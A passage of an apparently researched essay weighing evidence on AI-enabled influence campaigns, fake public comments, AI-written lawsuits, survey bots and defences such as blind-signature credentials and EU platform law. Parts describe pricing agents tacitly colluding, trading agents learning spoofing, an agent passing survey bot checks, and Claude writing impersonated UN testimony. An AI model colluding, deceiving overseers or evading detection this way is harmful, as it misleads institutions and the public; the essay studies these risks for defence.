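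The closest evidence from a real market concerns older pricing software. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that profit margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted such software, as we would expect if the programs were colluding. But the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations had adopted it, and they could not see how the programs worked. Fish and colleagues also cite research in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others. Collusion could explain this, but so could better estimates of what customers will pay.

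Better data could distinguish between these explanations. A competition authority would need to know which sellers use which model, when each adopted it, what instructions it received, and what the products cost to supply. It could then run the agents in a private copy of their market, as Tran and Yu suggest, and force one of them to cut its price. If the others cut their own prices enough to make the first cut unprofitable, and did so in several markets, that would be strong evidence that the agents enforce high prices. If they ignored the cut, the authority would have to look for another cause of the high prices, such as habit or weak competition.

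Accidental interruptions could help test for collusion outside the laboratory. Suppose one seller's agent goes offline for a week and a person sets lower prices in the meantime. If competitors' agents retaliate, and prices return to the old level once the agent is back, changes in cost would not easily explain the pattern.

A vendor's update to its model could serve as a natural experiment on herding. Financial regulators would need trading records that identify the firm and exact model version behind each order. They could then measure how closely the trades of firms using that model matched before and after the update, and compare them with firms that saw the same news but used other models. If the first group's trades all shifted in the same direction on the day of the update and the other firms' trades did not, the shared model would be the likely cause. Current records do not allow this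 test. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct even one decision.

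## Whether mass AI submissions and distrust weaken institutions

Most public offices keep much poorer records of how AI affects them than stock exchanges keep of crashes, which they can time to the second. AI could weaken an institution by sending it more than its staff can handle, by impersonating the people and organisations it listens to, or by making the public stop trusting it. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, honest letters can overload a tax office, and one forged testimony can mislead a committee that has plenty of time to read.

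### Fake comments before AI

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it usually must invite and consider public comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General later found that about 18 million were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

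Fake comments came from both sides of the net neutrality debate. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) reports that major internet providers paid marketing firms more than $4 million to find supporters of the repeal, but the firms made up 8.5 million comments, for about 47 cents each. The investigators found no evidence that the providers knew of the fraud. Another 7.7 million fakes apparently came from a 19-year-old college student, according to GovTech's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*, so one person could flood a federal agency with comments years before ChatGPT.

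The commission did repeal net neutrality, but its chairman already favoured that, so the comments probably did not decide the matter. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law requires agencies to consider the substance of the arguments, not how many people make them. They add that high totals still attract press coverage, and that proposals rarely draw 100,000 comments.

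Until recently, anyone could inflate the comment totals on regulations.gov, the main federal comment site, without writing fake comments. The site's form asked how many people a comment represented and accepted any number up to 999,999. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (2026), Marcum and Haddad describe a test in which one proposal's displayed total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a change to federal grant rules when the true figure was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question in September 2026.

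### Comment campaigns in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent evidence that comments changed a decision comes from Southern California. In June 2025 the board of the region's air quality agency voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times article, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board.

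The evidence does not fully support that headline. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's founder, Chazz Clevinger, denied using AI in this campaign. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency never definitively concluded that AI had written the emails.

The agency had good reason to suspect that some of the emails were fake. One thanked its executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had drafted, and several in different names came from a single address. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, but only five replied. Two confirmed their emails, and three said they knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of senders who knew nothing could be from about 15% to 95%. Clevinger says his company contacted more than half a million people. If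 so, only about 4% of them would have had to respond to produce 20,000 genuine emails.

The emails' effect on the vote is just as uncertain. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action, and about 250 people joined the meeting to argue for or against. But the rules would have passed if two of the seven people who voted against them had voted in favor, so the emails could have changed the outcome by swaying only a few people.

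Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. Takemura reports that ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area denied sending emails that regulators received in their names. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed authors had not written them. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that 22 state and local officials asked for an investigation of two Californian campaigns. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, has an interest in the outcome because it had supported the rules in Southern California.

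Other campaigns still resemble the one in 2017. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of nearly 12,000 comments that supported a federal proposal on retirement savings. The comments followed five templates, and some carried the names of dead people. Bloomberg found five cases in which people said that they or their relatives had not sent the comments. The article gives no evidence that AI wrote them, and a language model could easily have produced more than five versions. More than 30,000 comments opposed the proposal, so the campaign did not even make it look as if most commenters supported it.

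These cases provide better evidence that people's names were misused than that AI was involved. AI would make such campaigns harder to recognise by their wording, but contacting the supposed authors would still expose the campaigns.

### Courts, complaint offices and records requests

Schmitz and colleagues looked for evidence of overload among 2,288 public services in 12 countries. They kept a case only if officials or another credible source blamed AI for a change in demand, which left 84 cases. Officials themselves blamed AI in 58 of them.

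In 87% of the 84 cases, people used a language model to write something and handled the rest themselves. The researchers found no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. Submissions became longer or more complicated in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, attribute most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI. Some letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages.

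The researchers describe the effects so far as moderate. They selected cases in which somebody had blamed AI, so the collection cannot show how common the problem is or whether AI caused it. Demand for some of the services had begun to rise before ChatGPT existed.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million US federal civil cases filed between 2008 and 2025. Plaintiffs without a lawyer brought 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards. Their filings rose by 55%, from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, while total filings rose by only 3%. The mix of cases therefore changed more than their number, although cases without lawyers may take the courts more work.

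Cohen-Sasson then checked 12,842 complaints by plaintiffs without lawyers for signs of AI, such as unusually even sentence lengths and words that language models favour. Among complaints written without a court template, the share with strong signs of AI was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release than before. The additional filings since the release make up about 35% of all filings by plaintiffs without lawyers. The two figures cover different sets of cases, but the gap suggests that the test misses a lot of AI use or that people also had other reasons to sue without a lawyer.

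The AI-like complaints cited more law but did no better. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and more of them ended before the defendant answered. Early dismissals limit the burden on courts, but they also suggest that AI helps people file cases more than it helps them win. About 79% of the AI-like complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in the sample before, so the pattern is not due to a few habitual litigants.

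Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose from about 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). About 88% concerned credit reports. The bureau sent most complaints to companies for a response, so much of the extra work fell on them.

AI is only one possible cause of this increase. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* points to a TikTok scam in which influencers told people to file complaints to claim money from an invented legal settlement. But the scam coincided with only about 15,000 complaints about the payment service involved over two months, less than half a percent of the annual increase. In February 2026 the bureau added pages of warnings to its complaint form. National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*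 reports fears that the warnings will discourage older people and poorer families from filing genuine complaints.

The evidence on public records requests is mainly official reactions. Schmitz and colleagues report that the Australian government cited a wave of AI-written requests when it considered bringing back fees. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) reports that the British regulator that handles complaints about refused requests gives priority to those with the most public benefit. Neither measure shows how many requests AI wrote.

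### Surveys that AI can answer

Governments also learn what people think from opinion polls, and many pollsters pay volunteers to answer online. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether an AI agent could pass for one of these volunteers. He published the results in the journal PNAS in 2025 as *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*.

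Westwood gave the agent an invented person's background, such as age, education and income. The agent kept track of its earlier answers and wrote as someone with that education might. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attempts at the attention checks that pollsters use to catch bots and careless people. It also passed questions designed to expose machines by asking for things that a model can do easily and most people cannot.

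Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers, at about five cents each, would have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election. This is less alarming than it sounds. If 735 of 1,500 people favour one candidate and 720 the other, sixteen fake respondents would reverse the lead. But a one-point lead is well within the poll's margin of error, so a careful reader would call the race a tie either way.

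Fake responses that push many polls in the same direction would do more harm, because averaging the polls would not remove the shared bias. Agents could also contaminate research. Westwood's agent could guess what a researcher hoped to find and answer accordingly.

The study shows what an agent can do, but it does not show how many surveys already contain AI answers. Pollsters had trouble with false answers before language models became popular. When the Pew Research Center tested an open online panel in 2022, 12% of respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

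Pew recruits its main panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses, which stops an operator from enrolling hundreds of invented people. Westwood recommends relying less on panels that anyone can join. Neither approach stops a real panel member from letting an agent answer for them.

### Borrowed and invented organisations

Officials may find it hard to recognise AI text even when they read each message. In a study published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University sent about 7,000 US state legislators tens of thousands of emails, some written by students and others by GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. Legislators answered the AI's emails only about two percentage points less often than the students'. A reply doesn't mean a legislator will change a vote, but the experiment shows that AI could get replies from elected officials years ago.

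An organisation's name can have more influence than a citizen's. The operation that Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates relied on such names. One user ran it through a Claude persona called "Deadshot", which had a standing instruction to help dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. The user created a front group that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and published human rights reports that the state had written.

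The user also used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation. Claude wrote full testimony for two named people to deliver at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council, so that diplomats would think they were hearing independent local witnesses to the war in Sudan. Neither speech mentioned the UAE. The operation also compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan, and ran about 300 fake influencer accounts.

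Anthropic could not confirm that anyone delivered the testimony or that the files reached their intended readers. A small staff could have written two speeches without AI. The deception depended on the borrowed names, although Claude made it easier for one person to write the speeches alongside the rest of the operation.

A Russian network described by Meta invented the "International Burke Institute", which posed as an academic body in Israel and published a "Burke Sovereignty Index" that supposedly measured countries' independence. The operators used the index to argue that some countries were losing their sovereignty to the United States, NATO and the European Union. They also made AI videos of analysts and journalists who did not exist, and posted fabricated papers by invented authors on real academic hosting platforms.

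The institute had a very small audience. Meta removed 24 accounts and pages, which had about 200 followers on Facebook and 200 on Instagram. The network had spent about $6,400 on advertisements, or roughly $16 per follower. Papers on an academic platform can still be read without followers, because a student or a chatbot may find them years later. Meta does not report that anyone cited the papers, so the operation is evidence only of an attempt to enter academic debate.

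The clearest known success is still the Russian hoax email to schools in Peru, and AI contributed little to it. Impersonation seems most dangerous when an institution acts on a message without checking who sent it.

### Whether knowing about fakes lowers trust

Fakes might also do harm by making people doubt genuine speech. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested this in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020) by showing 2,005 people in Britain versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions left more people uncertain than deceived, and people who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less. The researchers assigned the videos at random but could not assign uncertainty, so the evidence that uncertainty causes distrust is weaker than the evidence that the videos cause uncertainty.

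Warnings about deepfakes can also increase distrust. In two experiments that John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow published in 2022, such warnings made people more likely to disbelieve real videos and did not help them spot manipulated ones.

Research on bots also supports part of the worry. Harry Yan, Menczer and colleagues reported in 2023 that people overestimated how common bots were. After an exercise in telling bots from humans, people rated bots' influence on others higher than before and were less sure they could recognise bots themselves. In an earlier experiment by the same group, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to mistake conservative humans for bots, which supports the fear that people will dismiss genuine opponents as fake. Neither study involved swarms of AI agents.

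A politician caught in a scandal could exploit this doubt by falsely calling the story misinformation, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, published in the *American Political Science Review*. Participants learned of real scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians. A false claim that the story was misinformation raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did.

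The tactic worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video. The liar's dividend therefore seems real for an individual politician, but the tactic did not reduce people's general trust in the media. The experiments took place before convincing AI video became common, so the result for video may no longer hold.

### From doubt to emergency measures

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that doubts spread by agents could make the public accept "emergency" measures, such as a postponed election, but they cite no evidence for this. For that to happen, agents would have to lower confidence, and the lower confidence would have to make people accept the measure.

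There is some evidence that false claims can lower confidence in institutions. After the 2018 midterm elections, Nicolas Berlinski and colleagues showed Americans unsupported claims of fraud. The claims reduced confidence in elections, mostly among Republicans and supporters of President Trump, and corrections did not measurably repair the damage. But support for democracy did not fall. This is a problem for the warning that distrust weakens institutions, because people can doubt one election and still want the next one to take place.

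In a 2017 survey, Ariel Malka and Yphtach Lelkes asked Republicans whether they would support postponing the 2020 election if Trump said this was necessary to ensure that only eligible citizens could vote. About 52% said yes, and support was higher among people who believed that fraud was common. The question was hypothetical, and people who believed in fraud may simply have trusted Trump more. The result shows that many people might accept such a measure when a leader they support proposes it, but it provides no evidence that anonymous accounts could win that support without him.

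Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues extend the warning to Mali and Ethiopia, where armed conflict and weak trust in institutions already make governing harder. Only about 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most common source of news in 38 African countries surveyed, so agents would reach many people only indirectly. The researchers argue that this may offer little protection, because journalists, politicians and civil servants are more likely to be online and could mistake fake agreement for national opinion. The argument is plausible, but they present it as a future risk and have not measured it.

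Trust has also fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. Pew found that 77% of Americans in 1964 trusted the federal government to do what was right at least most of the time. That share fell to about a quarter by the end of the 1970s, after the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, and was 22% in 2024. Swarms therefore cannot explain most of the decline, which happened long before social media existed.

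Overloading institutions could add to distrust even if nobody spreads lies. Schmitz and colleagues cite research in which people's experience of public services strongly predicted their trust in government. If AI-written claims double the wait for a benefit decision, applicants may lose trust in the office, and with good reason, since its service has become worse.

### Checking senders, decisions and trust

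To find out how many comments are genuine, an agency would have to contact a random sample of the supposed authors. About 300 replies would let it estimate the share of false comments to within six percentage points. At the response rate in Southern California, just under 3%, it would have to write to more than 10,000 people to get that many replies. The people who replied might also differ from those who did not, so the agency should telephone some of the people who did not reply.

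To test whether the number of submissions sways decisions, researchers could ask former regulators to judge invented proposals. All the regulators would read the same arguments, but researchers would tell some that 50 people had made them and others that 20,000 had. If the larger number changed the regulators' decisions, mass submissions would be dangerous even where the law requires officials to ignore the number of submissions.

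Measuring effects on trust would require a longer study with two comparisons. For the first, researchers could randomly assign participants to read either accurate reports about an exposed network of AI accounts or unrelated news, then ask them over several months whether they believed genuine posts and trusted election officials. The second could test the emergency claim using a fictional country, to avoid damaging confidence in a real election. Participants would read doubts about the country's electoral commission from many apparent citizens, the same doubts from its president, or neither. They would then say how far they trusted the commission and whether they would accept a postponed vote.

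If the citizens' posts lowered trust but did not make people more willing to accept a postponement, the warning about AI swarms would lack its crucial step. If only the president's words increased acceptance, the main danger would come from the leader, and agents would matter mostly by helping him.

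## Which defences the evidence supports

People who fear AI swarms want platforms to hunt for fake accounts and check that users are human. Sceptics would rather reduce the demand for false stories than the supply. People who worry about markets and institutions want different rules for exchanges and public offices. Hardly anyone has tested these remedies against AI agents, so the case for each depends mostly on how operators have behaved so far and on what would be lost by adopting it if the fear proved wrong.

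### Bans and refusals by AI companies

An AI company can train its models to refuse harmful requests, and it can look for customers who misuse them and close their accounts. Banned operators often open new accounts, so Anthropic also builds software that recognises their habits. Companies can also warn each other. After OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender, Anthropic found the Kenyan operation that wrote tweets in batches of 50.

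AI companies sometimes ban accounts early in an operation. In June 2026, Anthropic closed an account used to build a commercial system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The system was still a pilot, and its makers had more than 255 fake accounts, apparently held for later use.

Many account bans stop operations that were already failing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI tech and tariffs* describes a campaign linked to China that spread false claims about compromised ChatGPT user data. Most of the campaign's posts drew little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI put it in Category One, the lowest category of the Breakout Scale.

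Operators can also continue without Anthropic's models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that some switched to open models when the company's safeguards caused them too much trouble. A consultant for Mali's security authorities had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system, which the government later ran locally with other models. In another case, hackers used a stolen key to someone else's AI service for about three weeks, so closing the account would have harmed the victim of the theft.

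Open-weight models make this a lasting problem because they are nearly as capable as closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the general ability score of the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026. That model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Even a perfect ban from closed models would therefore deny an operator only the latest three months of progress, which propaganda rarely needs. In the British persuasion experiments, extra training made a small open-weight model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

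Governments could restrict open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. A ban could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, and American law has little effect on models released in China. A ban would also take away useful tools. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

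Bans by AI companies are still worth having. They do fairly little harm to honest users, apart from some loss of privacy, and they give investigators evidence. Most of what the public knows about the Iranian exile network and the 70 fake news sites comes from the operators' prompts. But refusing more requests pushes more operators towards models that nobody else can monitor.

### Duties for platforms

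Schroeder, Cha and colleagues want platforms to scan live traffic continuously for accounts that behave too much alike, with public audits of the results. A useful audit would count both the planted networks a platform misses and the genuine users it wrongly flags. The researchers also want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account, and to have a process for correcting errors.

They acknowledge that officials could enforce such a law selectively against platforms they dislike, and that many of the politicians who would have to pass it spread misleading material themselves. The researchers therefore favour commercial penalties, such as excluding platforms that break the rules from app stores and advertising markets. Somebody would still have to decide which platforms had broken the rules, and that decision would also be political.

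The researchers worry most about defensive agents that would answer a swarm with accurate, clearly labelled messages, because a government could use such agents to drown out its critics. They would allow them only with independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as manipulation.

One proposal for users is optional "AI shields", which would score posts for signs of a swarm and let people label or hide them. Many of the labels would be wrong, and warnings about deepfakes have already made people doubt real videos. Swarms could also falsely report genuine opponents to the shields. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues add that online labels and corrections may not reach people who hear a falsehood offline, for example on the radio. An optional filter would probably do little harm, but there is no evidence that it would protect many people.

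Cutting off the money looks more promising. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest that platforms pay nothing for content that swarms spread, ignore fake engagement when they rank posts, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. The best evidence for this comes from X, where Chinese-language fake accounts became far more active soon after the platform began paying users for engagement. The payments may not have been the cause, and a state-backed network can operate without them. But mistakes would do less harm than with removals, since a person who wrongly loses a payment can still post.

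The researchers also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified incident reports. Regulators could then act on the reports under their own laws. Tips between companies have already exposed operations, which suggests that sharing evidence works. However, an observatory would depend on platforms for data, and news of exposed networks might make people more suspicious of real accounts.

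### Proof that an account belongs to a person

A platform could ask every account for a credential that only a real person can get, without learning anyone's name. The cryptographer David Chaum described one way to do this, the blind signature, in the early 1980s. The signer never sees what they are signing, as if they were signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper that copies the signature onto the page inside.

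1. An issuer, such as a passport office, checks that the applicant is a real person who has not yet received a credential for this platform.
2. The applicant's phone picks a random number, disguises it and sends the disguised version to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number and sends it back.
4. The phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
5. The platform checks the signature and makes sure that no other account has used the same number.

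In the RSA signature system, the issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses them so that raising any x below N to the power e and then to the power d, and keeping only the remainder after division by N, gives x again. The signature on a number m is m^d. To disguise m, the phone picks a random r and sends m × r^e. The issuer raises this to the power d and returns the result, m^d × r. The phone then divides by r, leaving the signature m^d.

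Suppose N is 33, e is 3 and d is 7, and the phone picks m = 5 and r = 2. The phone multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, divides by 33 and sends the issuer the remainder, 7. The issuer computes 7⁷ and sends back its remainder on division by 33, which is 28. The phone halves this to get the signature, 14. The platform cubes 14, gets a remainder of 5, which matches m, and accepts the signature. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, so it cannot recognise 5 or 14 if the platform later shares its records. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, but the issuer and the platform could still guess who someone was if that person used a credential a minute after collecting it.

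The credential limits how many accounts a person can hold, but it does not show who writes the posts, because its owner can sell it or let an agent use it. If people rented theirs out for $20 each, 1,000 accounts would cost an operator $20,000. That might stop a small spammer but not an intelligence service. A government that issued the credentials could also give itself as many as it liked.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising ways to make manipulation more expensive, but say that "'proof-of-human' is no panacea". Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks endanger privacy, and thieves can hijack verified accounts. Periodic checks would reduce hijacking but exclude more people. If a platform or government replaced anonymous credentials with real names, it would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, and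 users might struggle to tell whether an issuer had kept its promise not to track them.

Because of these risks, credentials are better suited to being an optional signal than a condition for speaking. Even optional credentials must be backed by a real check. One of the European Commission's complaints against X was that anyone could buy its "verified" checkmark without the company properly establishing who was behind the account.

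### Halts, liability and registration in markets

Exchanges halt trading based on price, so they do not need to know whether a fake or an agent caused the move. American exchanges pause all share trading if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. None of the three false reports described earlier led to such a halt, because two caused much smaller falls and the third pushed prices up. Single shares have their own limits, typically 5% or 10%.

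Trading halts are better suited to runaway selling, such as the flash crash of 2010. But traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. China dropped its market-wide halt rule in January 2016 after the rule had stopped trading twice in four days, and many observers blamed such a rush for the stoppages.

Liability would give owners a reason to test their agents. EU rules already make investment firms test trading algorithms before use, monitor them in real time and keep records, according to Ren and colleagues. American law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it, which is hard to apply to an agent that has learned the behaviour because it is profitable. Making owners liable for their agents' orders, regardless of anyone's intent, would close that gap.

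Such a rule would also spare courts from having to find the decisive step in a failure, because they would need to know only whose agent placed the orders. Ren and colleagues cite a test in which the best method for diagnosing failures in groups of agents found the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Owner liability is little help against herding or tacit collusion, however, because each owner may contribute only a small part of the harm and break no rule.

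Registration could give regulators the details they need to test for herding, because each order would carry a code for the agent, its owner and the exact model version. A forger who spreads a false story and then trades by hand would not appear in the register, and registration does not steady prices by itself. It mainly gives regulators evidence they now lack, at a modest cost to firms that already keep detailed order records.

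### Checks, limits and samples in public offices

Identity checks and per-person limits work against one operator using thousands of invented names, but not against thousands of real people. A blind credential could let each person comment on a proposal once, anonymously, but it would still exclude people without documents.

A simpler precaution against borrowed names is to contact the organisation being named. A phone call to the education authority, on a number the school already had, would probably have exposed the Russian hoax in Lima. Committees that hear testimony could likewise contact the organisation a witness claims to represent. Each check takes a few minutes, so this is practical for unusual requests but not for every letter.

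An office that wants to know what the public thinks can survey people at random addresses, as Pew does for its main panel. It should not count messages for this purpose. A survey costs more, but an operator cannot enlarge the sample with fake names.

To learn what arguments people are making, staff can read a random sample of the comments. If a share p of all comments contain an argument, the probability that none of the n comments in the sample contains it is about (1 − p)^n. Suppose staff read 500 of 20,000 comments. They have less than a 1% chance of missing an argument that appears in 1% of the comments. But if a single engineer points out a fatal flaw in the proposal, there is only a 1 in 40 chance that they read her comment.

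That is a serious problem where the law requires officials to consider the substance of every argument. Software could group similar comments, so that staff read a few from each group and every comment that fits no group. But agents could write comments that look unique, which would add to the number staff must read individually. Sampling also can't settle benefit claims or lawsuits, because everyone who files one is entitled to a decision. The offices and courts that handle them need more staff, better software or simpler rules.

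### Law and capacity in late 2026

The European Union has the most extensive law on platforms. Under it, the European Commission can place special duties on platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population visits each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of these services in August 2026. Listed services must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from fake accounts, and must pay for a yearly independent audit. This is close to what Schroeder, Cha and colleagues want, but the audits check whether a platform complies with the law, not how many networks it misses.

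Enforcement is slow. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and published its preliminary findings on 3 December 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*. It said that Meta had failed to adapt its defences to fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, often automatically. Meta can still reply, and a final decision could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The case suggests that the law can be used against automated fake accounts, but fraud is easier to define than political manipulation.

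Enforcement has also become a dispute between governments. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included restricting researchers' access to public data. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). But Elon Musk is trying to overturn the fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is joining his case.

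The EU's AI Act adds labelling rules, originally scheduled for August 2026. AI companies must mark synthetic material in a form that software can read, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose them. These rules may help the public recognise AI material from honest sources, but an operator who uses false identities is unlikely to label the posts, and one who runs an open-weight model can remove the marking.

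Since 2019, California has banned undeclared bots that deceive people to sell them something or influence their vote. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or nearly all automated, so accounts whose posts a person approves may not be covered. Congress has not passed a general law of this kind. The title of The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) refers to the gaps that remain.

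American capacity to counter foreign influence has also shrunk. In 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the office had helped to censor Americans. The *Science* article raises a similar concern about official power over speech, but the closures also removed people who tracked foreign governments. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes a retreat from debunking disinformation campaigns and warning the public about them. According to Nextgov's *Inside America's next information war* (2025), much of the work is shifting to private companies.

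Outside researchers are poorly placed to take over. Menczer says in the article republished by Stuff that the administration has also cut funding for research on these campaigns, and that researchers have lost the platform data they need to detect them. Platforms have reduced their own teams too, which is one reason detection has become harder, according to a discussion in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*. EU law lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks in Europe, but researchers studying an American election have no equivalent right.

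### Remedies that make sense on all three views

Restoring access to data is the defence with the strongest support. The sceptics' best evidence, the study of the 2016 Russian campaign, depended on matching survey answers with posts from Twitter. People who fear swarms need similar records to show that anything has changed, and nobody can answer DiResta's question about how these campaigns affect public opinion without them. Regulators need trading records that identify agents. Giving researchers access carries risks. For example, one researcher passed data on millions of Facebook users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Platforms could reduce the risk by letting approved researchers analyse the data on secure computers without taking copies away.

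Ending payments for fake engagement also makes sense whether or not swarms are persuasive, because it removes one reason to build them and stops platforms from paying for spam. Checking who sent an unusual request, and gauging public opinion with random samples instead of message totals, would protect institutions even from forgers who use no AI.

Compulsory proof of personhood and government-run defensive agents are much harder to justify without better evidence that swarms change opinions. Proof of personhood would exclude some genuine users from the start. If the sceptics are right, either measure would restrict or distort public debate while preventing little harm.
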